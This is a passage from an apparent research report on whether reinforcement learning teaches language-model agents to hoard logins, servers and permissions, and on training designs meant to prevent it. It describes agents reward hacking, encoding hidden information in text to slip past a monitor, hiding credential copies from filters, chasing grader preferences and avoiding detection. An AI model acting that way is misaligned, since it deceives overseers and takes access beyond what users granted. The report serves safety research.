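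This result is evidence against the view that today's training has already produced strong acquisitive tendencies. It is weaker evidence against the fourth premise, which concerns agents that were rewarded for acquisition during training. If developers reset most environments between tasks, as published methods suggest, the models that Azarm and Wei tested got little reward for acquisition.

The nearest evidence on whether rewarded behavior spreads beyond training comes from reward hacking. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its own training environments then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), looked for the same effect outside a company's private training setup, at the UK's AI Security Institute. A reader of the paper pointed out that misalignment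 was rare on every test except one, called Frame Colleague, and that the margins of error were fairly wide. The same reader noted that a prompt inviting the model to hack during training led to the most misalignment on average, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results.

A model rewarded for cheating in training may learn that it is the sort of agent that cheats, whereas rewarding it for reserving servers within its quota does not imply bad character. Authorised acquisition should therefore spread to other tasks as a working habit, while unauthorised acquisition should also lead to more general misconduct, but nobody seems to have tested this.

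Accurate grading would not necessarily stop acquisitive behaviour from spreading beyond training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes most of the misbehaviour it describes to poor grading of work that is hard to check. It adds that the way training environments are built could also reward a behaviour, which could then appear in real use. A training environment might correctly reward an agent for accumulating permissions because they help there. The agent could then accumulate permissions while doing one small job for a client.

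As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have rewarded language-model agents for gathering resources and then measured whether they gather more in unrelated settings. The closest design is *Spillover model organism*, a model cds-jb released in 2026. It adds a small set of trainable weights to Qwen3-14B and trains them on synthetic documents about an AI finishing its current task, to measure how far the trained attitude spreads to related topics, up to endorsing self-preservation and the weakening of human oversight. But documents can teach a model to agree with a statement without rewarding the model for acting on it, so this design can't show what reinforcement would do.

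Experimenters could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same files carried over between tasks. One copy would get a single score for each sequence of tasks, which rewards acquisition, and the other would get a separate score for each task. The experimenters would then put both copies in new environments with idle servers, spare credentials and unspent money, where nothing the agents gather affects their score. If the copy scored task by task took something in 5% of runs and the copy scored by sequence did so in 10%, about 220 runs of each would make the difference twice its standard error. The experimenters would also need to repeat the training several times, since two copies can differ by chance.

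### Four lessons that fit the same rewards

If the copy with the shared score does gather more, it could have learned any of four things, each with different consequences after release.

An agent rewarded for acquiring resources may learn a habit tied to particular tools, such as copying logins into a notes file when it works on a certain kind of software. It may learn a general tendency to secure resources first, whatever the task. It may learn to pursue reward within the episode, and gather resources only because it expects them to raise its score. Or it may develop a goal that extends beyond the episode, for which money and access would be useful whether or not anyone is scoring.

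| Situation | Habit tied to tools | General tendency | Pursuit of reward | Goal beyond the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar kind of resource is available | Ignores it | Gathers it | Gathers it if it raises the score | Gathers it if it serves the goal |
| No later task will count | Gathers as before | Gathers as before | Stops | Continues if the resource will survive |
| The agent learns that the grader deducts points for leftovers | Gathers as before | Mostly gathers as before | Stops | Stops, or hides what it has |
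| The agent can have full reward for misbehaving, after which the developer withdraws it | Little effect | Little effect | Accepts | Probably declines |

These predictions describe pure cases, and a real model could mix all four. Testers should also clear the agent's memory before testing, because an agent can repeat an exploit just by remembering where to find it, as happened in the Wordle games.

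Gathering resources does not by itself show that an agent has a bad goal, because an agent that wants exactly what its owner wants would also build the search tool if it had enough work ahead. The tests are more informative about an agent's goals when the resource belongs to somebody else, or when only the agent could benefit from it.

### Does a longer episode produce longer goals?

The length of an agent's training episodes may affect whether its goals extend beyond them. Carlsmith considers training in which an action's consequences a month later still affect the update. An agent that pursues reward over a month has much more opportunity to behave in the ways people fear from an agent with lasting goals. For example, it could support an attempt to seize control of the reward process, as long as the attempt succeeded within the month.

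Even a month-long episode is limited, because no update can depend on what happens in the far future. Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that training produces goals that extend beyond the episode is that training penalizes a model for giving up reward within it. This reason is just as strong for a month-long episode as for a five-minute one, but it doesn't apply to a model that is already hiding its aims in order to score well.

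Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because a model trained on them will have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and will understand those consequences better. If ambitious goals need a set of supporting habits and beliefs, long-episode training will have supplied more of them. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model used to caring about a year is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future. He can't justify this intuition, and he doubts that an appeal to simplicity would help, since "five minutes" isn't meaningfully simpler than "a month".

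Resetting the sandbox after every task removes the reward for acquiring resources across tasks, but it also removes some of the training pressure against wanting to. Training penalises a lasting goal only when the model has a chance to sacrifice reward for it. A model whose sandbox is wiped after each task has few ways to invest in the future, so it could care about the future without losing reward. If episodes affected one another, training would penalise that preference, because a model that spent effort helping a later episode would do worse on the current one.

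Carlsmith's other case needs only short episodes, because people reward an hour's work according to the long-term profit they expect it to bring. A company that used year-long attempts instead would have to wait a year for each update, even if it ran thousands in parallel. Training on short episodes is intended to make the model care about long-term profits that no update ever measured, but if it fails, the model may learn to impress the judges instead.

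For acquisition, these short episodes could be riskier than long ones. A judge who sees a large cash reserve or broad access to customer systems may take it as a sign of good prospects and reward it immediately. The supposed benefit can then lie as far ahead as the judge can imagine. Judges' forecasts are also noisier than real results. A judge might see that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it does to everyone else. Carlsmith thinks this makes it easier to instil the wrong long-term goal by accident.

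Carlsmith also thinks developers may avoid the problem by building long-running agents from trained parts, without training the whole agent directly on long-term results. In *Scheming AIs*, he estimates that if developers used standard methods to train a capable, goal-directed model on varied, long, real-world tasks, there would be about a 25% chance overall that it would perform well in training partly to gain power later. He thinks training on shorter tasks could lower that probability.

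### Grabbing reward within the month

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of highly capable AI at Google DeepMind, has a more reassuring prediction. Speaking only for himself in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that developers won't run reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, and that he expects it to cover "a week or a month at most". He argues that such training would naturally teach an agent to take every opportunity, including cheating, to get a high score by the end of that period, which is very different from having a goal so ambitious that taking over the world would serve it.

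Shah accepts that deception learned on short tasks could plausibly extend to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out. He thinks preventing it is worth a lot of effort, but he doesn't think one should predict it by default.

His prediction still allows a lot of acquisition. By the formula used earlier for the cache, preparation that makes an agent 25% faster is worthwhile if it takes less than a fifth of the total time. That allows almost 34 hours of preparation in a week of continuous work, and almost six days in a 30-day month. An agent that cares about nothing after the month could still spend most of the first week collecting servers and permissions, but it would have no reason to keep them afterwards or to go on collecting near the end.

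An opposing argument from 2026 is that long tasks change a model's character. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate the people who wrote its training text, and gathering computing power doesn't help with that. So a model that still mostly imitates a helpful assistant will gather power only where it predicts such an assistant would. Reinforcement learning reinforces each action according to its effect on the final reward, and the longer the task, the more an action's later effects matter compared with how it looks on its own. On this view, models shift from imitation to pursuing results as developers spend a larger share of computing on reinforcement learning and use longer tasks that require more general problem-solving.

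People who make this argument accept that there is a buffer. Pretraining comes first and seems to have a stronger effect than later training, and decent behaviour rarely interferes with solving a maths problem. They still expect developers to use up the buffer, because agents that pursue results are valuable and a company that held back could lose its lead.

The two positions are largely compatible. Shah's is about how far ahead an agent's goals reach, while the argument about imitation is about how strongly the agent pursues them. Training could produce an agent that is quite ruthless until the end of the month and indifferent to everything after it. Losing the restraint that comes from imitation would make both the pursuit of reward and a general tendency to gather resources more likely. Concluding that the agent would also have goals that outlast the episode takes a further step, and the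 best available support for it is Carlsmith's tentative point about habits of long-term thinking.

### How long an agent takes its episode to be

The length of an episode in training doesn't determine how long an agent will think its episode is in deployment. Mallen raises this question in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), which is about agents that want to do well in training or selection for its own sake. He defines an episode as this report has so far, so an episode need not match one transcript. If a model does a job and then gets a separate reward for checking it, the job and the check belong to different episodes. Several agents working on parts of one project could share an episode.

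There may be no reward in deployment, and Mallen thinks it is ambiguous what a reward-seeking agent would do then. It might behave as though it were still in training, in case it is. If it thinks the grader will score it as soon as it finishes a small job, it has little time to accumulate anything. If it regards its whole deployment as one long episode, large-scale acquisition makes much more sense, and in the extreme case, disempowering the people who control the reward might too. Tarsney expects arguments about power to predict behaviour best when agents have a chance of near-absolute power, which an agent with $500 and a vending machine does not have.

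Acquiring resources can raise an agent's expected score even if the agent thinks its episode is probably short. Building the search tool lowers the score on the current task by 0.1 and raises the score on each later task by 0.02. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that only the current task counts and a 20% chance that 50 later tasks count too. Building the tool then changes its expected total score by 0.2 × 50 × 0.02 − 0.1 = +0.10. The tool breaks even when the chance of the long episode is 10%. So an agent trained entirely on single tasks might start to acquire resources in deployment because it suspects that its score now includes later tasks.

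Mallen separates three things that such an agent could want:

| What the agent wants | What it would do about a useful server |
|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Get the server if it raises the score that all the actions share |
| Return on the action | Get it only if this raises the credit for the present action |
| Influence in deployment | Get it if this helps the model stay in use, even at some loss of reward |

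The first two lead to the same choices when there is one undiscounted reward at the end of a task, because every action then receives the same credit. They can lead to different choices when training credits actions differently. Suppose the server raises the shared score by 0.05, but the developer deducts 0.06 from the credit of whichever action requests it. An agent that wants a high shared score makes the request. An agent that cares only about the credit for its present action leaves the request for a later step, where the same reasoning applies, so it never gets the server. Mallen thinks this kind of selfishness could make an agent safer, because taking over the world would require more than one action. He adds that the agent might still find ways to cooperate with itself across actions.

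An agent that wants influence in deployment is harder to detect. It would turn down a reward that exposed it and avoid any theft that might lead the company to withdraw it. Authorised gains, such as broad permissions or customers who find it hard to switch, would suit it better. Mallen also warns that developers could create such agents by accident. If they keep discarding models that visibly chase reward, they may end up selecting one that avoids notice.

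These motives may also change during deployment. Redwood Research describes how one copy of a model might take up an ambitious goal during a difficult job and pass it to other copies through shared memory. If each of 10,000 copies independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would. (The figures are invented, and most such goals would presumably have little effect.) When memory persists, a release-day test is a less reliable guide to how the model's copies will behave a month later.

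### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One proposed way to detect a reward-seeking agent is an *honest test*. The developer truthfully offers the agent control of its own weights and training in an isolated container, and watches whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that wants only reward on the episode should accept, even though this reveals its motive, while one that wants to stay in use should refuse.

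But the agent has to believe the offer, and a developer who trains against the behaviour may just teach it to be suspicious. This difficulty has come up with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people who saw the model's reasoning at the end of one stage of training often dismissed it as merely seeking reward on the episode, but counters that "we can't tell what it is". Almost any interaction set off very long reasoning about what the test was really for, which makes it hard to know what a given choice means.

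In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model on invented documents that describe opposite grader preferences, then compare how the copies behave, without making them an offer. In one test, the model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a coding task. They use checkpoints (saved versions) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

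| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Preferences that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In a separate comparison using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a version trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while the ordinary version shifted by 33.

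This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what earns reward, which fits Shah's prediction. But it comes from one company's training run of a version the public never used, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The measure can distinguish the pursuit of reward from a fixed habit, but Højmark and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as protecting a lasting goal.

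Nobody appears to have applied the method to acquisition, though it would fit well. Experimenters could give one copy of a model documents saying that each task is scored separately, and give another copy documents saying that a single score covers a month of work. If the second copy reserved more servers and kept more credentials, the behaviour would be driven by its belief about how long its episode lasts, and developers could change the behaviour by changing what the model believes about scoring. If both copies acquired the same amount, training would have left either a habit that no longer depends on the score or a goal that never depended on it. Experimenters could then try to distinguish the two by offering a resource that is useless for that goal.

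## Training designs that limit which later rewards count

A developer can keep resource acquisition from being worthwhile for an agent by changing what survives a task or which later rewards count towards an action. Many such designs lower the number of later tasks that effectively count (the bracketed term in the break-even condition). Building the useful search tool is worthwhile only if this number exceeds 5, but copying the leftover login is worthwhile once it exceeds 0.1. Lowering the number gradually therefore stops an agent from building the tool long before it stops the agent from copying the login.

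### Full, random and partial resets

A full reset restores files, memory, accounts and balances to a fixed starting state after every task. The survival probability s is then zero, so neither the tool nor the login can increase later rewards. The agent also gets no practice working with what an earlier task left behind, although most real jobs require it. The robot models in *CRONOS* did better on later tasks when trained with fewer resets.

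A full reset fails when something useful lies outside what it restores, such as the outside machine that ROME connected to, an account opened elsewhere or a message left with another agent. It also doesn't remove the incentive to acquire resources that increase reward within the same task.

Resetting at random times keeps some of the practice. Suppose the developer has a fixed probability of wiping everything before each task, and gives one undiscounted score for a very long sequence of tasks. With the earlier numbers for the tool and the login, the net gains are as follows.

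| Chance of a reset before each task | Gain from building the search tool | Gain from copying the login |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.08 | +1.78 |
| 25% | −0.04 | +0.58 |
| 50% | −0.08 | +0.18 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.002 |
| 100% | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Random resets have an advantage over scheduled ones because no time is better than another for building the tool. If the developer reset everything after every tenth task, an agent that knew the schedule would gain by building the tool during the first four tasks of each block.

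Under a shared score, resets also reward an agent for protecting what it has. With a 50% chance of a reset, the login is worth about 0.18 over 20 later tasks, while a copy that survives every reset would be worth 3.98. The agent could therefore give up nearly 3.8 points of reward to hide a copy and still end with a higher score. The break-even model assumed a fixed chance of survival, but here the agent has a strong reason to change it.

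A partial reset keeps the notes about the task and removes credentials and balances. It sets s to zero for the login and leaves it near 1 for the search tool, which is much closer to what a developer would want. The main drawback is that the agent also loses legitimate access. It has to ask for that access again before every task, and it gets no practice at managing a budget across several jobs.

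A filter that deletes passwords from the notes file will miss some. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing a login each time it ran, copying one would gain very little on average (the 90% row of the table). But a login written in a form that the filter doesn't recognise will probably get through every time. If 10% of logins are in such a form, copying one gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 − 0.02 = +0.38 on average over 20 later tasks, and training will favour the forms that get through. Changing the passwords between tasks is safer, because a hidden copy then no longer works.

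### Cutting credit at task boundaries

A developer can instead let everything carry over between tasks but give the agent no credit for rewards on later tasks. The developer runs several attempts at a task from the same inherited state, compares them on that task's score alone, and passes one of the resulting states to the next task. This sets the credit window N to zero. The agent can still learn to use what it inherits, including by checking whether old notes are out of date.

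Whatever the agent builds up for later now has a payoff of −c − pL. For the login that is −0.02, as intended. For the search tool it is −0.1, so training actively discourages useful preparation. A clear handover note, a tidy folder or a comment explaining an odd piece of code each takes a little time and earns nothing. The hints in *Connect the Dots* would lose nearly all of their reward under this rule. (The sequence training by Froger and his co-authors may or may not cut credit in this way.)

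Another drawback is that as the agent learns during training to leave less behind, it also inherits less, and so gets less practice at using inherited state. To make up for this, a developer would have to supply good notes, perhaps written by people or another model.

The cut hides the incentive to build things up but doesn't remove it, so it works only if the learning method keeps to the boundary. Q-learning sometimes failed to do so in the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used. A similar error could arise if a developer trained a second network to rate an agent's individual actions without including the inherited files in its input. Suppose agents that save logins usually start with one they saved earlier. Tasks in which the agent saves a login would then average a reward of 0.78, and the others 0.60. The network would estimate that saving a login adds 0.18 to the task's reward,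 when it actually lowers it by 0.02.

### How MONA replaces later reward with a judgement

If limiting which later rewards count leaves good preparation unrewarded, a developer could have somebody judge the preparation and reward it directly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Acquiring a login now and using it later fits that description if the developer wouldn't want the agent to do so.

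Training proceeds in four steps:

1. The agent works through a task as usual, and the developer records each step.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, looks at each action in its situation and estimates how useful it will be for what follows. The overseer doesn't see what actually followed.
3. The developer adds this estimate, the *approval*, to whatever reward the step itself earned.
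4. Training treats every step as an episode of its own and reinforces the action according to that sum.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the discounted return from that step onwards. MONA credits the action at step i with

rᵢ + fᵢ

where rᵢ is the step's own reward and fᵢ is the approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only the overseer's foresight teaches it to do so. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under MONA has an incentive to influence the current step's state, reward and approval, and no incentive to influence later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

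In the break-even condition, MONA replaces the whole sum of later benefits with a single number. If f is the extra approval for acquiring a resource, then

payoff = f − c − pL

An overseer who expects 20 more tasks might value the search tool at 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, which gives a payoff of +0.3. The same overseer could recognise that the agent had no permission to keep the login and give it no approval, which leaves a payoff of −0.02. Shorter windows and random resets can't distinguish the tool from the login in this way.

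Approval also arrives immediately, so luck on later tasks doesn't obscure it. By the measure used earlier, the noise in an ordinary shared score takes about 56 sequences of tasks to fall to the size of the tool's +0.3 gain, compared with about three single tasks when approval is consistent. The agent will therefore quickly learn whatever the overseer favours, even if the overseer's judgment is poor.

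### Three experiments

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether reward from the second step also counted towards the first.

In Test-driven Development, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness, and that score counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs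 of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second experiment, Loan Applications, has the model summarise an application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers set up the data so that the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in 100%. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Agents trained with MONA reached about that level. Ordinary agents exceeded it, while their penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to describe one nationality's finances in a gloomier tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, scores fell sharply for the ordinary agents but not for the MONA agents.

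The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentions of nationality were rewarded, and the agents still hid nationality in the tone. A model can therefore learn to encode information even when nothing penalises it for stating that information openly. A filter meant to strip credentials from an agent's notes may miss credentials encoded in this way.

Camera Dropbox, the third experiment, is a small grid puzzle. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game once it sees a box go in, but the agent can first push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. This is close to a pure case of acquisition, because the agent gives up a few hundredths of a point early to gain a whole extra point later. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, ordinary training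 ended with the agent exploiting the camera in 91.5% of games and playing as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also removed the habit from an agent that had already learned it, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a fourth setting that comes closer to cutting credit between tasks. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more in half of them. When they learned from one auction at a time, they bid up to their limits. The researchers expected agents trained on the whole series to take turns winning for a penny. These agents tried this, giving hints such as "I'm not going to push very hard this round", and their rewards briefly rose, but they then went back to ordinary bidding. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup, so the result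 is weak evidence either way.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns a long plan only if the overseer can see its value. If the overseer judged perfectly, the agent would learn the best possible policy. If the overseer rates an action by how well a particular expert would do from there, an agent that optimises fully will do at least as well as that expert. It may still miss actions that look wrong to the overseer but turn out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that baffled top players at the time.

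Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, thinks the example is less damaging than it sounds, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. Lee took the move seriously once he saw it, and the commentators found it unusual but didn't call it a blunder. In their interview, David Lindner, who worked on MONA, made the same point about judging research proposals. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Without such results, estimates of how much MONA limits performance are mostly guesswork. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still catch and fix most reward hacking.

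A developer can recover some performance by counting real rewards within a window of the next few steps and using approval only for anything later. In Camera Dropbox, longer windows usually improved performance, especially when the approval was noisy, but they also made blocking the camera more common. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that blocking took more boxes, longer windows became safe. A window is therefore safe only if it is shorter than the quickest exploit. For the coding agent, a window long enough to reward the search tool covers six later tasks, so it would also reward copying the login, which brings reward after one.

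Real overseers will also be less reliable than the one in the puzzle, whose approval came from an ideal solution. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that overseer with two small models that learned to predict intended and hacked behaviour, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version showed no hacking, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, as his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of hacking is not yet reassuring, because an agent that can barely play the game has had little chance to cheat.

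### If the overseer approves of acquisition

An overseer who favors an agent having more resources will teach it to acquire them, and may do so faster than the actual rewards from later tasks would. Suppose the overseer thinks a saved login will help with 20 later tasks and gives the agent 0.2 points for each, or 4 points in total. The agent receives all 4 points immediately, so a later reset doesn't stop it from learning to acquire resources.

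Sometimes this is what the developer wants, as with the search tool. The risk comes from approval based on predicted results. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the job themselves. Further along, the overseer relies on a prediction market or a simulator. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested an intermediate version in Loan Applications, where a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the result served as approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary.

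Filan and Lindner discuss when a careful human overseer would make the same mistake. If the overseer doesn't foresee that a step leads to high reward, they won't approve it. If they foresee both the reward and how the agent will get it, they won't approve a bad method. The danger arises when the overseer correctly expects high reward but can't see that the method is bad. Lindner thinks this is unlikely. It seems quite plausible for resource acquisition, though, because an overseer can expect broad access to a customer's systems to speed up work whether or not the agent will misuse that access. An overseer who reads "requested administrator access, future jobs will take half the time" may well approve.

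A different problem arises when the overseer doesn't notice what the agent is doing. Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since these were correct and should have scored just as well. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably preferred thorough tests slightly, and that with equal scores training wouldn't have favored either kind of test. Likewise, if copying the login takes no effort and the overseer neither approves nor objects, an agent that already has the habit of copying it will keep doing so.

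MONA also doesn't restrict what happens within a single step. If a developer treats each command as a step, finding a login and using it are separate steps, but if a step is a whole four-day task, the agent can acquire and exploit resources for days before the overseer judges it. The agent also still gains by making a step look good to the overseer. Because each step earns only its own credit, this training might favour agents that care only about the return on the present action.

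### Scoring an action as though permissions had not changed

MONA and the credit cut remove all later rewards from an action's credit. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove only the rewards that reach the agent through a protected part of the world. They call this part *delicate*, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to write and that deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A user's political opinions are one example.

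The developer chooses a default action. Any action's score is then the return it would bring if the protected part of the environment developed as it would under the default, while everything else responded normally to the action taken. In the paper's example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short path for a reward of 10. If the person's position is protected, pushing earns nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

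Now let the protected part be a coding agent's permissions. The agent will do three jobs for a customer under one score, and it passes each with a 60% chance. During the first job it can ask for standing access to the customer's servers, which lowers its chance of passing that job by two percentage points and raises the chance on each later job to 80%. Alternatively, it can write a reusable test script, with the same cost now and a chance of 70% on each later job. The default action is to do neither, and the customer then leaves the permissions as they are. (The numbers are invented.)

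| During the first job | Ordinary shared score | Credit cut after each job | Permissions protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does neither | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Asks for standing access | 2.18 | 0.58 | 1.78 |
| Writes a test script | 1.98 | 0.58 | 1.98 |

To score the request for access, the developer counts the later jobs at 60% each, as though the customer had never agreed, and gets 0.58 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.78. Asking then scores 0.02 less than not asking, while the script keeps its gain of 0.18. In the break-even condition, this scoring sets the later benefit b to zero only for permissions. If the customer later grants the access without being asked, the developer counts it from then on, and the agent learns to use it.

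An agent trained this way might not learn the useful skill of asking for wider access, because the request would earn it nothing even when it needs that access to finish a job properly. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should ask in that situation. A developer could set the default to the access a trusted agent would have received, so that normal permissions still count. Farquhar and colleagues allow any default that doesn't depend on the agent's own choice.

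The score is harder to work out than it looks in the table, because nobody observes how the later jobs would have gone with the old permissions. In a sandbox, a developer can copy the environment after the first job, remove the new permissions and run the remaining jobs in the copy, but this isn't possible with a real customer. According to the paper, experiments alone can't determine these effects over several steps without further assumptions.

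The agent can also get around a narrow definition of the protected part. If "permissions" means only the agent's own access rights, training would still reward it for persuading another agent with wider access to run its commands. An agent may change something even without an incentive to. In the simulated news site, scoring recommenders as though they hadn't affected readers' interests slowed the drift in those interests. This didn't noticeably reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But the interests still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were random. Likewise, if a setup screen selects "always allow" by default, an agent may collect permissions just by clicking through it.

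### Giving the inherited state to another learner

Context swapping worked in two small tests and failed on the simulated news site. Developers could adapt it to language agents by passing the files and accounts to a different model after each task. A login that one model saves would then help another model, and the model that saved it would not benefit.

Suppose two models handle alternate tasks in two workspaces. One always saves a login for the next task and the other never does. With the figures from the billing example, their average scores per task are as follows.

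| Who inherits the state | Model that saves logins | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| The other model | 0.58 | 0.80 |

When a developer keeps the higher-scoring of two models, swapping makes the developer discard the one that saves logins, which the developer would otherwise keep. Swapping also makes the developer discard a model that leaves good notes, so it penalises helpful preparation even more than a credit cut does. Under either design, preparation lowers the model's own score because it takes effort, but under swapping, preparation also raises the rival's score.

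Swapping workspaces works only when the learners are rivals, and copies of one model are not. Developers usually run many copies of an agent with the same weights and update those weights using every copy's attempts. If one copy saves a login and another inherits it, the second has the same habit and saves one for a third. Every copy scores 0.78, which is 0.18 more than a version without the habit scores, however often the developer shuffles the workspaces. A score that adds up several tasks has the same flaw, because the inheriting copy's successes are then credited to saving the login and change the weights that all copies share. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner its own parameters, so this is an inference from their explanation of why swapping works.

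Training separate models would restore the rivalry but take much more computing, and models that start from the same pretrained weights may share the habit anyway. Separate models also get their old workspaces back eventually, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. If ten models rotate and a login has a 90% chance of surviving each task, it is still there about 35% of the time when the first model returns. For a model whose credit window reaches that far, the expected gain is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, more than three times the reward it lost by copying the login.

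## Training designs that cap, price or expire what an agent holds

A developer who wants an agent to learn from whole task sequences may not want to reset everything between tasks or stop later rewards from reinforcing actions in earlier tasks. The developer can instead leave those rewards in place and penalize the agent for what it holds, make its holdings less useful, or make them expire sooner.

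The search tool and the leftover login show how much each design changes. Under a plain shared score, the tool (cost 0.1, benefit 0.02 per later task) brings a net gain from the sixth later task, and the login (cost 0.02, benefit 0.2) from the first. Ideally, a design would leave the tool worth building and make the login not worth copying. (Unless the text says otherwise, one undiscounted score covers all the tasks and nothing gets lost between them.)

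### Charging for use and for holding

A developer can deduct a charge when the agent acquires a resource, which raises the cost c, or on every later task while the agent keeps it, which lowers the benefit b.

| Charge | Later tasks needed for the search tool | Later tasks needed for the login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| 0.04 once | 8 | 1 |
| 0.01 per later task | 11 | 1 |
| 0.02 per later task | Never pays | 1 |
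| 0.2 per later task | Never pays | Never pays |

A uniform penalty has the same drawback as a shorter credit window, because it makes the tool not worth keeping long before it does the same for the login. The developer therefore needs separate penalties, such as 0.2 for each credential the agent still holds when a new task begins and none for scripts it wrote itself. That requires a fair estimate of what each kind of access is worth and a record of who holds it. Servers and tool calls are easy to meter, but a password saved in a notes file won't show up in billing records.

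*RetroAgent* (2026) trains a language model to plan how to make a molecule from available building blocks. Apart from one further term in the reward, a complete plan scores 1 point, minus up to 0.3 if the model searches too much and up to 0.3 if the plan is too deep. The search penalty is 0.02 for each call to a prediction model after the first 20. An incomplete plan scores −1, and an attempt without a single valid tool call scores −1.5.

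With these values, an agent can't raise its score by giving up to avoid the penalty for calls. A complete plan never scores below 0.4, which is at least 1.4 points better than failing, and not trying is the worst choice. But the penalty stops growing at 35 calls and doesn't apply to failed attempts, so a struggling agent has no reason to limit its calls.

Simpler charges can easily make giving up worthwhile. If a task takes 40 tool calls, each call deducts 0.01 points and a pass earns 1 point, an agent with less than a 40% chance of passing does best by not starting. Agents have already behaved similarly. Cursor's Composer asked questions to avoid penalties for risky edits, and GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money in the real-business test by selling nothing.

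*One Policy, Any Budget* takes another approach to thrift, by paying the agent for what it doesn't spend. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains search agents with a reward that includes

correct answer × (total budget − budget used) / total budget

where the first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training multiplies this by a second score, which compares the agent's spending with that of other correct attempts at the same question. The combined term gets more weight on questions that most attempts answer correctly. On hard questions, accuracy still dominates, which should limit the temptation to answer too soon.

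Under this formula, an agent that could persuade somebody to raise its search budget would earn more reward without searching less or answering better. An agent that answers correctly using 4 searches from a budget of 10 earns 0.6 on this part of the reward. With a budget of 20, the same 4 searches earn 0.8. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per search avoids this, because the penalty then doesn't depend on the budget.

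Telling an agent what a resource costs doesn't replace training it on that cost. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the prompt gave models the cost of tool calls and their remaining budget, but they didn't reliably make fewer calls as the cost rose. Adding charges to the reward also has a drawback, because each extra term gives the agent something new to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

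### Budgets that lapse

A developer can also give the agent a fixed budget for each task and attach no value to the unspent part. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) uses this kind of limit when running agents, though not when training them. Each agent tries to answer correctly within a set number of tool calls and tokens. If the unspent budget expires after each task, the agent can't save it for later ones.

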